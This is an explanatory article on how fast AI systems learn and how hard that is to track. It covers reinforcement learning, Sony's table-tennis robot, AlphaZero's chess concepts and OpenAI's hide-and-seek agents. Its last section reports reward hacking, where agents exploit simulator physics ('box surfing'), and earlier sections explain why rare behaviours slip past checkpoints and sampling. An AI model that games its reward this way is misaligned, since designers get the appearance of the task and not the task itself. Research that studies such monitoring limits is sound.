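# AI systems that learned a task rapidly, and the limits of tracking what they learn

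## Training, speed and the ways of watching a model learn

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure starts with roughly random weights and changes them slightly in each of thousands or millions of rounds, until the network does its task well.

Progress over a training run is often uneven. A network can stay poor at a task for most of the run and then master it within a small part of what is left. A plateau is a period in which the measured score hardly changes. An abrupt transition, which many papers call a "phase transition" after the term in physics, is a large change in measured behaviour within a small fraction of training. Some systems also pick up a new task in minutes, from an example or a few instructions, without any change to their weights. Such fast learning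 makes it hard for developers to track what a network can do while they are still training it, because a quick change gives them little to observe.

### The basic terms

Suppose a small network is learning noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The network takes in the board and outputs a probability for each empty square, and the program draws its next move from those probabilities. This rule for choosing the next action is called the *policy*. At the start, the policy is close to random guessing, so each of the nine squares on an empty board gets about an 11% chance.

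The program plays a game to the end. One complete attempt during training is a *rollout*. The program then receives a *reward*, a number the designers chose to represent success, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make moves from games that went better than average slightly more likely, and moves from games that went worse slightly less likely. In the simplest version, the size of the push is the reward minus the average reward. If the average is 0.2, every move in a won game gets a push of 0.8 upwards and every move in a lost game gets one of 1.2 downwards. One such update of the weights is a *training step*, and the whole method is called *reinforcement learning* (RL).

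This is pretty crude, because a won game can contain terrible moves, and they get the same push as the good ones. It still works because, over many games, a terrible move turns up in more losses than wins, so the net push on it is downward. The crudeness is one reason RL tends to need so many rollouts.

The program also needs an opponent. In *self-play* the opponent is a copy of the program itself, so it is never far too strong or far too weak. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess within hours, learned this way. But self-play makes improvement hard to track, because a program that plays itself wins about as often as it loses throughout training. To see improvement, engineers have to match the program against something that stays the same, such as an older version of itself. To keep older versions, they regularly save a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*.

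Because the policy draws its moves at random, a single attempt at a problem can mislead. Imagine a position in which crosses can force a win, and a program that finds the win in 5% of its attempts. The measure *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For this program, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 40% and pass@100 is over 99%. So whether it "can" solve the position depends a lot on how many tries it gets.

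The same formula gives one explanation of plateaus. RL can only reinforce successes that occur. Suppose the reward is 1 for solving a hard position and 0 otherwise, the policy solves it once in 10,000 attempts, and each training step uses 100 rollouts. Then about 99 steps out of 100 contain no success. In those steps every reward equals the average, so the formula produces no weight update. If the success rate rises to 1 in 100, about 63% of steps contain at least one success, and learning can then go quickly.

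### Hours, experience and computation

A claim that a system learned a task "in a day" could refer to elapsed time, the amount of experience or the amount of computation (the total arithmetic). Suppose the noughts-and-crosses program needs 100,000 games, which take eight hours on one computer. Spreading the games over eight computers cuts the time to one hour, but the amounts of experience and computation stay the same. A network that is ten times larger and needs only 50,000 games would learn from half as much experience but use about five times as much computation.

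Sony AI's table-tennis robot, Ace, is a good real example because these measures differ so widely for it. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-jointed arm, nine cameras that locate the ball 200 times a second, and three more camera units that measure spin by following the logo printed on the ball. During a rally, a policy picks a new action every 32 milliseconds.

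That policy learned entirely in simulation, one shot at a time. A rollout begins with a ball already in flight towards the robot. It ends when the robot hits the ball, when the ball gets past the racket or goes out of play, or when the planned motion would make the arm collide with the table or itself. Some of the starting balls come from a statistical model of human shots, and others are synthetic. The reward has separate terms for missing the ball, hitting it without returning it, and returning it successfully, with extras for things like spin or landing position. No opponent takes part, so this is not self-play. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, said in Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) that the robot improves by playing against itself, but that does not match the training method in the paper.

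The training also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action and so guides the updates to the policy. In the simulator, the critic receives the true position and spin of the ball, while the policy gets only noisy, delayed measurements like those from real cameras. The policy can therefore learn from accurate feedback without depending on information it won't have in a real match. Peter Dürr, who led the project, told Sony AI that he didn't believe in this approach until he saw the results.

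The team trained Ace's rally policy in simulation and moved it to the real arm without further training. Dürr and colleagues do not report how many hours the simulated training took or how much computation it used. Training started with 200,000 actions from a simple starter controller, which at 32 milliseconds each come to a bit under two hours of simulated play before the policy itself began choosing actions. This is a minimum, and the total is presumably far larger. The hours of simulated play would also differ from the elapsed time, because thirty simulated workers collected experience in parallel.

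Sony AI started the project in 2020, and the robot went from juggling a ball to cooperative rallies, then to matches against stronger and stronger players. Meanwhile, the engineers improved the cameras, the arm and the simulator's physics. One could truthfully say either that Ace learned table tennis with zero hours of real practice or that it took five years.

The official test took place in April 2025, with licensed umpires and close to standard competition rules. Ace played best-of-three matches against five elite players, who had more than ten years of experience and trained about 20 hours a week. It won three of the five matches and seven of the 13 games. It lost both of its best-of-five matches against professionals from the Japanese league, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, winning one game out of seven. Ace won points mostly by getting the ball back. Dürr and colleagues found that its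 winning shots were no faster on average than its other successful returns, while the humans won points with shots that were harder than their usual ones.

Ace's results were different a year later. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists nine sessions between February and April 2026 against eight professionals with current or recent world rankings. Ace won at least one match against each of them except a man listed as Ono. These are the company's own figures, and five of the nine sessions were internal tests with no outside umpires. In the four sessions with outside umpires, Ace won every match against Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the world in women's singles, and Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals. It won half of its matches against one of the other two players and a third against the other.

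The match results don't show how much of the robot's improvement came from learning, so they can't be read as a learning curve. Sony AI attributes most of the improvement to retraining. The policy network roughly doubled in size and the critic grew about eightfold, to around 51.5 million weights, so each training step takes more computation. The training shots now included some from the 2025 matches and from later sessions with professionals. But the team also fitted stronger motors, took more than 4 kg off the robot, corrected the physics models and cut the delay in ball detection from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds, and the robot faced different opponents.

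John Billingsley, who helped to start robot table tennis in 1983, made a related complaint in the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis*. He didn't want to belittle the achievement, but he thought Sony had used "sledgehammer techniques", since a human with two eyes has little chance against so many cameras. His complaint is fair, because Ace reacts in about 20 milliseconds and an elite player in about 230, by Sony AI's figures. A win for Ace therefore reflects the whole machine, and only partly how well the policy learned. But the policy still had to learn to return balls with heavy spin, which fast cameras alone can't do.

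### A thousand tasks in a day

Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) taught another robot much faster, using a very different method. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, a robot arm learned 1,000 everyday tasks from one demonstration each, in under 24 hours of a human demonstrator's time, or less than a minute and a half per task. Earlier systems that learned many tasks by imitation needed an average of 175 to 250 demonstrations per task.

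The usual approach, behavioural cloning, trains a network to copy demonstrated motions, so that the skill ends up in the weights. The thousand-task robot instead stores each demonstration in memory. When it gets a task, it goes through these steps:

1. It searches its memory for the demonstration that best fits the written task description and the shape of the object in front of it.
2. It estimates how the new object sits compared with the one in the demonstration.
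3. It moves its gripper to the matching starting position.
4. It replays the recorded motion.

When the system encounters a mug it has never seen, it acts as though this were the mug from the demonstration. That often works, because people pick up most mugs in about the same way.

In this system, then, "learning a task" means storing a recording. The 24 hours include the time people spent demonstrating but not the work of designing the method. The method already contains a lot of knowledge about handling objects, for instance that a task can be split into getting into position and then doing the motion. A "task" is also defined narrowly, as one kind of motion on one particular object, such as unzipping a certain round pink handbag, so unzipping another bag counts as another task.

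In controlled tests, the retrieval method with three demonstrations per task beat every alternative the researchers tried, including behavioural cloning, even when the alternatives had 50. The samples were small, with 36 trials on familiar objects and 24 on new ones for each data point. The methods that split a task into two parts improved quickly up to about ten demonstrations and then levelled off near 50. A single network that learned whole motions did poorly at first but improved faster between ten and 50. It has to discover the structure of a task from scratch, but Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake the others with enough data because it isn't limited to a structure that somebody else chose.

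### Ways of watching

The thousand-task robot's demonstrations are stored in a list that anyone can read. The skill of a network like Ace's is spread over millions of weights that mean nothing to a human reader, so observers have to work out what it has learned in some other way.

The easiest way to watch a model learn is to track its score, since a computer can record the average reward at every training step with very little extra computation. But a score covers only what the designers decided to count. Ace's designers wanted it to win matches, but they couldn't reward winning in the simulator because that would have required a realistic model of how human opponents play, so they rewarded good returns instead. Ace's reward could in principle rise for weeks with no change in its chances of beating anyone, and people could find this out only from real matches. A score can also stay flat while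 a model is learning something useful, so researchers look for *progress measures*, quantities that change steadily before the main score does. The best-known examples come from work on grokking.

Better tests tend to be slow or expensive, so engineers run them on checkpoints and not at every step. Here the spacing matters. Suppose an abrupt transition takes up 1% of a training run, and the engineers save a checkpoint every 5% of the run. If the transition is equally likely to start anywhere, the chance that a checkpoint falls inside it is

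1% ÷ 5% = 1/5

Suppose a transition takes 1% of a training run and engineers save a checkpoint every 5%. Four times out of five, the whole transition will fall between two checkpoints. The engineers will know that the network changed, but not whether the change took the full 5% of the run or only 0.1%. To be sure of getting one checkpoint during the transition, they would need to save at least every 1% of the run, or about 100 checkpoints in all. Getting five, enough to show the transition's rough shape, would take about 500. For a large model, each checkpoint is a very big file, and each needs testing.

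People can also read or watch samples of what the system does. This catches things that nobody thought to score. Ace tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than humans do, even when it would do better to step back from the table. Nobody designed this. Dürr told Sony AI that the habit "just emerged" from training and that the team doesn't particularly like it, since it may limit the variety of Ace's shots. The habit is easy to spot because it shows up all the time. Rare behaviour is another matter. If a behaviour appears in 1 of 1,000 attempts and someone reads 100 of them, the chance of missing it completely is

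(1 − 1/1,000)^100 = 0.999^100 ≈ 0.905

or about 90%. This is the pass@k formula again, only now the "success" is something the observer wants to catch. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the observer would have to read about 3,000 samples. Meanwhile, a system that makes a million attempts a day would show it about 1,000 times a day.

The two problems can also combine. If the rare behaviour exists only during the short transition, the engineers need a checkpoint saved during it (one chance in five) and then a sample that happens to include the behaviour (one in ten). Their chance of seeing it is about 2%.

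All of this assumes that the samples come from the right situations. Sony's simulator overestimated how much the air slows a very fast ball, so real smashes flew further than the robot's training had prepared it for. The team discovered the error only after the robot began to play against people who could hit that hard, and no number of gentle rallies would have revealed it.

The remaining methods examine the inside of the network. A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen concept from the network's internal activity. In the noughts-and-crosses example, they could record the activity for a few thousand boards, label each board by whether the opponent is about to complete a line, and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe does well on boards it wasn't trained on, the information is present in the network. Researchers can estimate when the information appeared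 by repeating this at each checkpoint.

During Ace's training, Dürr and colleagues made the policy network reconstruct the true state of the ball from its own internal summary of the camera data. This is similar to using a probe, except that it changed the network, which a probe does not do.

Probes have two weaknesses. Researchers have to choose the concept in advance, so a probe for threats won't reveal a trick that nobody has thought of. A probe can also find a concept that has no effect on the network's moves. The noughts-and-crosses program might represent a threat accurately and still fail to block it. Researchers can test for an effect by altering the activity that represents the threat and seeing whether the move changes.

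In reverse-engineering, researchers go further and try to work out, step by step, the calculation that the weights carry out, well enough to predict what the network will do on new inputs. If they succeed, they can determine whether the network has learned a general rule or a set of special cases, which they often can't tell from a score. But the work is laborious and much harder on large networks than on small ones, and an account of one part of a network can leave out another part that does the same job differently. It also requires saved weights. If the checkpoints skip over a transition, researchers can't analyse the network partway through it unless that stretch of training is rerun.

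## AlphaZero: superhuman chess within hours, and when it learned what

In late 2017 DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google, presented two related programs, AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both started from random weights and learned only from self-play, and within hours or days they overtook programs that were already superhuman. Four years later, a team that included a former world chess champion trained AlphaZero on chess again and worked out roughly when the network had learned what.

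### The learning loop

Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by copying human experts. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a loop in which a neural network and a search procedure keep improving each other. AlphaZero uses the same loop with a few simplifications.

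The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is the policy, a probability for each possible move. The other is the *value*, a number from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win) that estimates how the game will end. The search, a method called Monte Carlo tree search, uses both to look ahead:

1. The program starts from the current position and tries out moves in its memory. In each position it picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions this move has led to so far, and U is a bonus for promising moves that the search has rarely tried.
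2. When it reaches a position that is new to the search, it runs the network there to get a value and a fresh set of move probabilities.
3. It adds that value to the averages of all the moves on the path.
4. It repeats this 800 times (1,600 in AlphaGo Zero) and then makes a real move, favouring the moves that the search visited most.

If P is the network's probability for a move and N is the number of visits so far, the bonus follows the rule

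U ∝ P / (1 + N)

Suppose a player has two legal moves, and the network gives a quiet move 90% and a sacrifice 10%. For simplicity, let U equal P / (1 + N). The quiet move starts with a score of 0.9 and the sacrifice with 0.1, so the search tries the quiet move first. If the quiet move leads to positions with a value of −0.3, its score drops to 0.15 after one visit and to 0 after two. The search then tries the sacrifice. If the sacrifice leads to positions worth 0.5, its score stays above 0.5 and it gets all the remaining visits. The sacrifice ends with 798 of the 800 visits, which reverses the network's initial ranking.

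The program plays a whole game against itself in this way. For every position it stores the board, the share of visits that each move received (π) and the final result for the player whose turn it was (z, which is 1, 0 or −1). The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the following quantity, the *loss*, smaller:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value v. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities p approach the search's shares. In the example, it starts at about 2.3 and would fall to about 0.7 if the network raised the sacrifice's probability from 10% to 50%. The last term penalises large weights θ, which keeps the network from fitting its data too closely. The next search starts from better probabilities and values, so it finds better moves, and the network then learns from those.

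This loop gives the network much more to learn from than the result of the game. In the simple kind of RL that the noughts-and-crosses program used, every move in a won game is reinforced equally. AlphaZero's search produces a separate target for each position, so a good move can become more likely even if the program went on to lose.

AlphaGo Zero's training also included a regular test, in which a new version of the network had to win 55% of its games against the best earlier version before it took over self-play. AlphaZero's training had no such test and always used the latest weights for self-play. Because training no longer included a measurement of strength, DeepMind had to measure it separately, by playing saved versions against each other and against a fixed opponent.

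### Speed and hardware

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had taken several months to train, in test games with 0.4 seconds of thinking time per move. After 72 hours, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues set the two programs against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0, running on four TPUs (Google's specialised AI chips) against AlphaGo Lee's 48.

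The program's Elo rating, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, rose smoothly throughout the run, but its play changed much more than the smooth curve suggests. After three hours it grabbed stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours its games involved influence and territory, and after 70 hours they contained several battles at once. A *ladder*, a sequence of captures that can run across the whole board, is one of the first things human players learn. The program learned to handle ladders much later than most other basic ideas, and nobody could have spotted this gap from the rating alone.

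A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185. When the researchers switched off the search and had the network always play its first choice, the rating was 3,055. So a large part of the program's strength came from looking ahead during the game, and the full program's wins are not enough to judge how much the network has learned.

AlphaZero followed in December 2017. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, each for 700,000 steps. They compared these networks with leading programs for chess (Stockfish) and shogi (Elmo), and with the earlier Go programs.

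| Game | Time to overtake a strong program | Full training | Self-play games | 100-game match: won–drawn–lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 9 hours | 44 million | 28–72–0 against Stockfish |
| Shogi | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 12 hours | 24 million | 90–2–8 against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 34 hours | 21 million | 60–0–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero needed a great deal of hardware to learn chess in four hours. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to play the games and another 64, of a newer type, to train the network. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. Over the full nine hours of training, AlphaZero played about 1,400 games of chess a second. Measured by games played, it learned very slowly. It needed millions of games, while a person who plays ten a day for 50 years plays about 180,000.

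### The match against Stockfish

The AlphaZero network that played the match against Stockfish had trained for nine hours. Newspapers reported that AlphaZero had mastered chess in four hours, which is how long it took for its estimated rating to pass Stockfish's. That estimate came from games with one second per move, whereas each program had one minute per move in the match.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, thought the match results meant little. Stockfish contains a lot of code for deciding when to spend extra time on a move, and a fixed minute per move made that code useless. He also objected that Stockfish had far too little memory for its 64 threads and that the version used was a year old. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival program Komodo, argued that an opening database would have made the match closer. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that Stockfish was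 basically running on what would be his laptop.

Nakamura's complaint about hardware is only partly fair. AlphaZero used its 5,000 TPUs for training and played the match on four. It also examined fewer positions, about 80,000 a second against Stockfish's 70 million. Still, a TPU suits a neural network and does little for a program like Stockfish, so it's hard to say what equal hardware would mean.

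DeepMind answered many of the objections in the final version of the paper, published in *Science* in December 2018. The new match used a newer version of Stockfish and gave it 32 times as much memory, tables of solved endgames, and three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000, lost six and drew the rest. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 57%, down from 64% in the first match, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points instead of about 100. The critics were therefore right that the first match had overstated AlphaZero's lead, but AlphaZero was still the stronger player.

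The dispute hardly affects the claim that AlphaZero reached superhuman chess. Stockfish was already far better than any human, so AlphaZero must have surpassed the best human players before it surpassed Stockfish. But the dispute does affect the four-hour figure, because AlphaZero would have taken longer to surpass a better-prepared Stockfish.

Shogi shows how much such figures depend on thinking time. Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote software that Elmo ran on, noticed that AlphaZero's shogi rating levelled off at most 100 to 200 points above Elmo's. AlphaZero had overtaken Elmo about a sixth of the way through training, so the rating suggests that the rest of training added little. But AlphaZero scored 91% in its match against Elmo, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 points. DeepMind measured the rating at one second per move and played the match at one minute per move, and Silver, Hubert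 and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra time than its opponents did.

### One method, three networks

When AlphaGo Zero appeared, the psychologist Gary Marcus warned that it might contain its programmers' implicit knowledge of how to build machines for problems like Go. He wanted to see the design tested on other problems, and AlphaZero partly did this by learning chess and shogi as well as Go. Those two games suit this kind of network less well than Go, because their pieces move in different ways and can act across the whole board. The team still kept almost all the settings the same for the three games, apart from the amount of random noise that made the search try unlikely moves.

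But *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained on shogi or chess can't play Go well. It still concludes that AlphaZero's design must contain some element of general learning. DeepMind supplied the complete rules, and the program used them in every search to work out the position after each move. Few tasks outside board games come with a perfect simulator, so AlphaZero's speed is weak evidence about how fast a similar system would learn a task without one.

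### Reading chess concepts out of the network

For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained new copies of the chess network for 1,000,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. Most of their analysis examined the network alone, without the search.

The researchers began with probes, simple models that estimate a concept's value from a network's activity. A concept here is any rule that assigns a number to a chess position. "Has both bishops" is 1 or 0, and "mobility" scores how freely a side's pieces can move. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish's method of evaluating positions and wrote 116 more, such as forks, pins and whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

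The chess network processes a position in 20 stages, or blocks, and each block produces 16,384 numbers, its activations. A probe for a graded concept like mobility multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted concept = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The team fitted the probes' weights on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested the probes on 30,000 others. They penalised probes for using many activations. The probes had to be simple because a powerful one could learn to compute the concept itself, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero.

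For graded concepts, the score is r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. An r² of 0.75 means the squared errors are a quarter as large as they would be with that constant guess. For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

Everything about a position is already on the board, so the network can't add information, only make it easier to read. The researchers therefore fitted probes to the raw board as well. If a probe works just as well on the board as on the network, as happens with the number of pieces each side has, its success isn't evidence of what the network has learned. The researchers also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that a probe couldn't succeed at just any target.

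They repeated the procedure for each concept at every block and at many checkpoints, and drew the results as "what-when-where" plots. Each plot covers one concept (what) and shows the probe's score as the height of a surface over training step (when) and block (where). If the network learns the concept, the surface rises during training, often starting at a particular depth.

### The order in which concepts appeared

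Many concepts began to be easier to predict from AlphaZero's network at around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through training. Stockfish's overall score for a position was almost impossible to predict from the network early on. The r² for that score began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, passed 0.75 by 64,000 and levelled off at about 128,000. The timings are probably approximate, since the step counts double each time, from 16,000 to 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000.

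Some of the concepts were surprisingly complex. One probe predicted whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn. Its accuracy increased from block to block, which suggests that the network works out some of the opponent's replies before any search begins.

Probe scores for several concepts that involve pawns stayed near zero throughout, perhaps because the probes were penalized for using many activations and a board usually has more pawns than other pieces. In well-trained networks, threats were easiest to read in the early blocks and much harder in later ones, so a researcher who examined only the final block would have missed them. The network may use threats for an intermediate calculation and then discard them, or store them in a form that a simple probe can't read.

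The team looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's scoring rule doesn't need to account for such a capture, because the rest of the program plays out the exchange first. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for what comes next.

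To see how the concepts relate to the network's own judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict its value output from a handful of them:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the concepts, and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. A large weight w means that the concept is strongly associated with the network's judgement. The weight for material, the total worth of the pieces, grew first, mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000. When the team used only piece counts, the weights settled after 128,000 steps close to the textbook values of three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen, which AlphaZero had not been given.

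### The burst of opening knowledge

The network's opening moves changed even more suddenly. White has 20 possible first moves, and for the first 25,000 steps the network gave them all roughly equal probability. Then it quickly began to favour two standard moves, 1.d4 and 1.e4, which push the queen's pawn and the king's pawn two squares, respectively. It adopted 1.e4 over about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training.

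Black's replies to 1.e4 changed in the same period. The four most familiar of the 20 possible replies (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) together started with 20% of the probability, as expected by chance, and reached 80% between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps. After 1.e4 e5, the network briefly favoured 2.d4 before switching to 2.Nf3. It kept refining its openings for hundreds of thousands more steps.

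McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had to learn the value of material before it could learn openings. Until it scores a position lower for a lost knight, good openings score no better than poor ones. Once it does, good openings lead to higher-scoring positions and the search starts to pick them. This explanation is plausible and fits the order of events, but the team didn't test it, for instance by delaying the learning of material to see whether the openings came later too.

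McGrath and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that the jump in openings came when the initial stock of positions from random games ran out. The network used up that stock within 250 steps, and the jump came at about 25,000. The copy of the network that plays the games is refreshed every 1,000 steps, so it had changed about 25 times before the jump. They acknowledge that refreshing it faster or slower would change when the jump happens. The figure of 25,000 steps is therefore specific to this set-up, which they had tuned for playing strength, and could differ in other versions of AlphaZero.

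The 2017 chess network trained at about 78,000 steps an hour. At that speed, adopting 1.e4 would take about eight minutes, and the whole burst of opening learning about 27. The researchers had a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave them around ten from the first period and 35 from the second, enough to show how the change unfolded. But they studied the checkpoints long afterwards. An engineer who wanted to react during training would have had to fit the probes and read their results within minutes.

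The burst also came long before AlphaZero could beat Stockfish, which took the 2017 network about 300,000 training steps. So AlphaZero suddenly learned basics that any club player knows, then became superhuman more gradually.

Human players' first moves became more varied over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero's became less varied during training. The researchers measured this variety by *entropy*, which is 4.32 bits if all 20 possible first moves are equally likely and 0 if everyone plays the same one. In three runs, AlphaZero's entropy fell from 4.32 bits to between 2.76 and 3.02, about the same as an even choice among seven or eight moves. In the 135 recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, entropy was only 0.33 bits because nearly everyone played 1.e4. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play. The comparison is rough because AlphaZero's training deliberately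 adds randomness, which keeps even bad moves from disappearing completely.

### Kramnik's comparison of checkpoints

The team also asked Kramnik to look for differences in how the checkpoints played. They played checkpoints against each other in three pairings and gave him a random sample of 100 games from each pairing. He wrote down his impressions before he saw the other results, including the probe results. McGrath and colleagues don't say that they hid which checkpoint was which, so he may have known which one had trained longer.

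- **16,000 against 32,000 steps.** The earlier version had a crude idea of what pieces are worth. It went into bad exchanges and lost on material, while the later one valued pieces soundly.
- **32,000 against 64,000 steps.** The main difference was king safety. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own.
- **64,000 against 128,000 steps.** The later version was much better at judging which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended well and won with the extra material.

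This agrees well with the measurements, in which material also came before king safety. It is one expert's opinion, though, and if he knew which versions were later, he would have expected them to be better.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics (short forcing sequences) before positional play (long-term planning). This is plausible because early in training the search considers almost every move and can't look far ahead. To test this, he picked ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and the team played 1,000 games from each set for each pair of checkpoints. From 32,000 to 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero improved by 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. From 64,000 to 128,000, the gains were 152 and 123.

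The differences are small and don't clearly show which skill came first. If AlphaZero learned tactics first, positional play should catch up later, but sharp openings showed the larger gain in both comparisons. Draws could also explain the smaller gain in quiet openings, which ended in draws more often (58% against 34% in the later comparison). Silver, Hubert and colleagues had already noted that frequent draws reduce Elo differences in chess. McGrath and colleagues themselves call the result circumstantial.

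The games show that AlphaZero's strength was rising quickly during this period. An observer with only the rating would have seen the improvement, but not that it had to do with piece values or king safety.

### Similar timing, different openings

Training starts from random weights and involves random moves, so two runs with the same settings produce different networks. The team repeated all the probes on a second run and found that the concepts developed very similarly. Someone who had studied one run could have predicted roughly when another network trained with the same settings would learn about material or threats.

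The choice of moves was less predictable. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move. Black's two main answers are 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence, and 3...a6, the traditional reply. The final networks of four runs gave them these probabilities:

| Run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin defence) | 3...a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
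| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Two of the four networks came to strongly favour the Berlin defence, and the other two strongly favoured a different reply. According to chess theory, the two moves are similar in quality, so nothing in the game forces a choice. Presumably a small early preference grows because the program gets more practice with the move it already plays, though the researchers didn't test this. Human players took a long time to appreciate the Berlin defence, which became fashionable after Kramnik championed it, but the two networks that favoured it settled on it soon after learning the basics.

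Neither answer is a mistake, so the difference is harmless in chess. But it means that the results of testing one trained network may not apply to another, even when their ratings and concepts match.

### What the probes can't settle

A high probe score shows a correlation, but the network might be computing something that usually accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. Researchers would normally test this by changing the concept, holding everything else fixed and seeing what the network does, but this is difficult in chess. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers could alter the network's activations directly, but that might produce a state that never occurs in normal play, and the output could then be meaningless. McGrath and colleagues discuss these options but don't carry them out, so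 their evidence that AlphaZero *uses* human concepts is weaker than their evidence that the concepts can be detected in the network.

There is also no r² above which a concept definitely counts as present. A low score for "threats" might mean that the network doesn't compute threats, or that it computes them but rates their seriousness differently from Stockfish.

The biggest limit is that researchers must name each concept in advance. The 209 concepts and the test positions all come from human chess. To get around this, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the network's activity into recurring patterns without needing a list of concepts. They extracted 36 patterns from each of the 20 blocks, 720 in all. One pattern in the third block appears to count how many enemy pieces can reach each square, and others trace the diagonal moves available to each side. The team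 could not explain most of the patterns in the later blocks, which are closest to the network's final choice of move.

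## Agents that found strategies their designers had not planned

AlphaZero's designers didn't choose its openings, but any win at chess counted as success. Other researchers have trained agents (programs that act in an environment to earn reward) that found strategies nobody had planned, some of which earned reward without doing what the designers wanted. Researchers call earning reward in this way *reward hacking*. It is hard to track because the reward goes up, as it also does when a system learns the intended task.

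### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

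A game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers can't move and no agent is rewarded, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the arena. After that, each hider gets 1 at every time step when all the hiders are out of sight, and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the arena loses 10. The reward doesn't depend directly on boxes or ramps.

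The agents learned by self-play and went through as many as six strategies:

| Strategy | Team | Episodes played so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building a fort from boxes and walls, and locking it | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Moving a ramp to the fort and jumping in | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them | Hiders | About 110 million |
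| "Surfing" on a box to the fort | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building the fort | Hiders | After box surfing |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But the seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box and ride it to the fort. This works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box that an agent is holding beneath it moves with the agent.

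With the default settings, the agents needed 34 hours and 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence, somewhat more than the rough count in the table. At this speed, about 3.9 million episodes an hour, the hiders learned to counter the ramps less than three hours after the seekers began using them, while the 270 million episodes between ramp defence and box surfing would take almost three days. Someone watching for the first two of those days could reasonably have concluded that the agents had finished learning.

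A smaller trial run might not have given any warning either, because training never converged when the team used a quarter as much experience for each weight update. The number of strategies also depended on how varied the arena was. With random walls, the agents found all six even with one player per team and a fixed set of boxes. Without walls, they found at most four, and only two in the least varied version.

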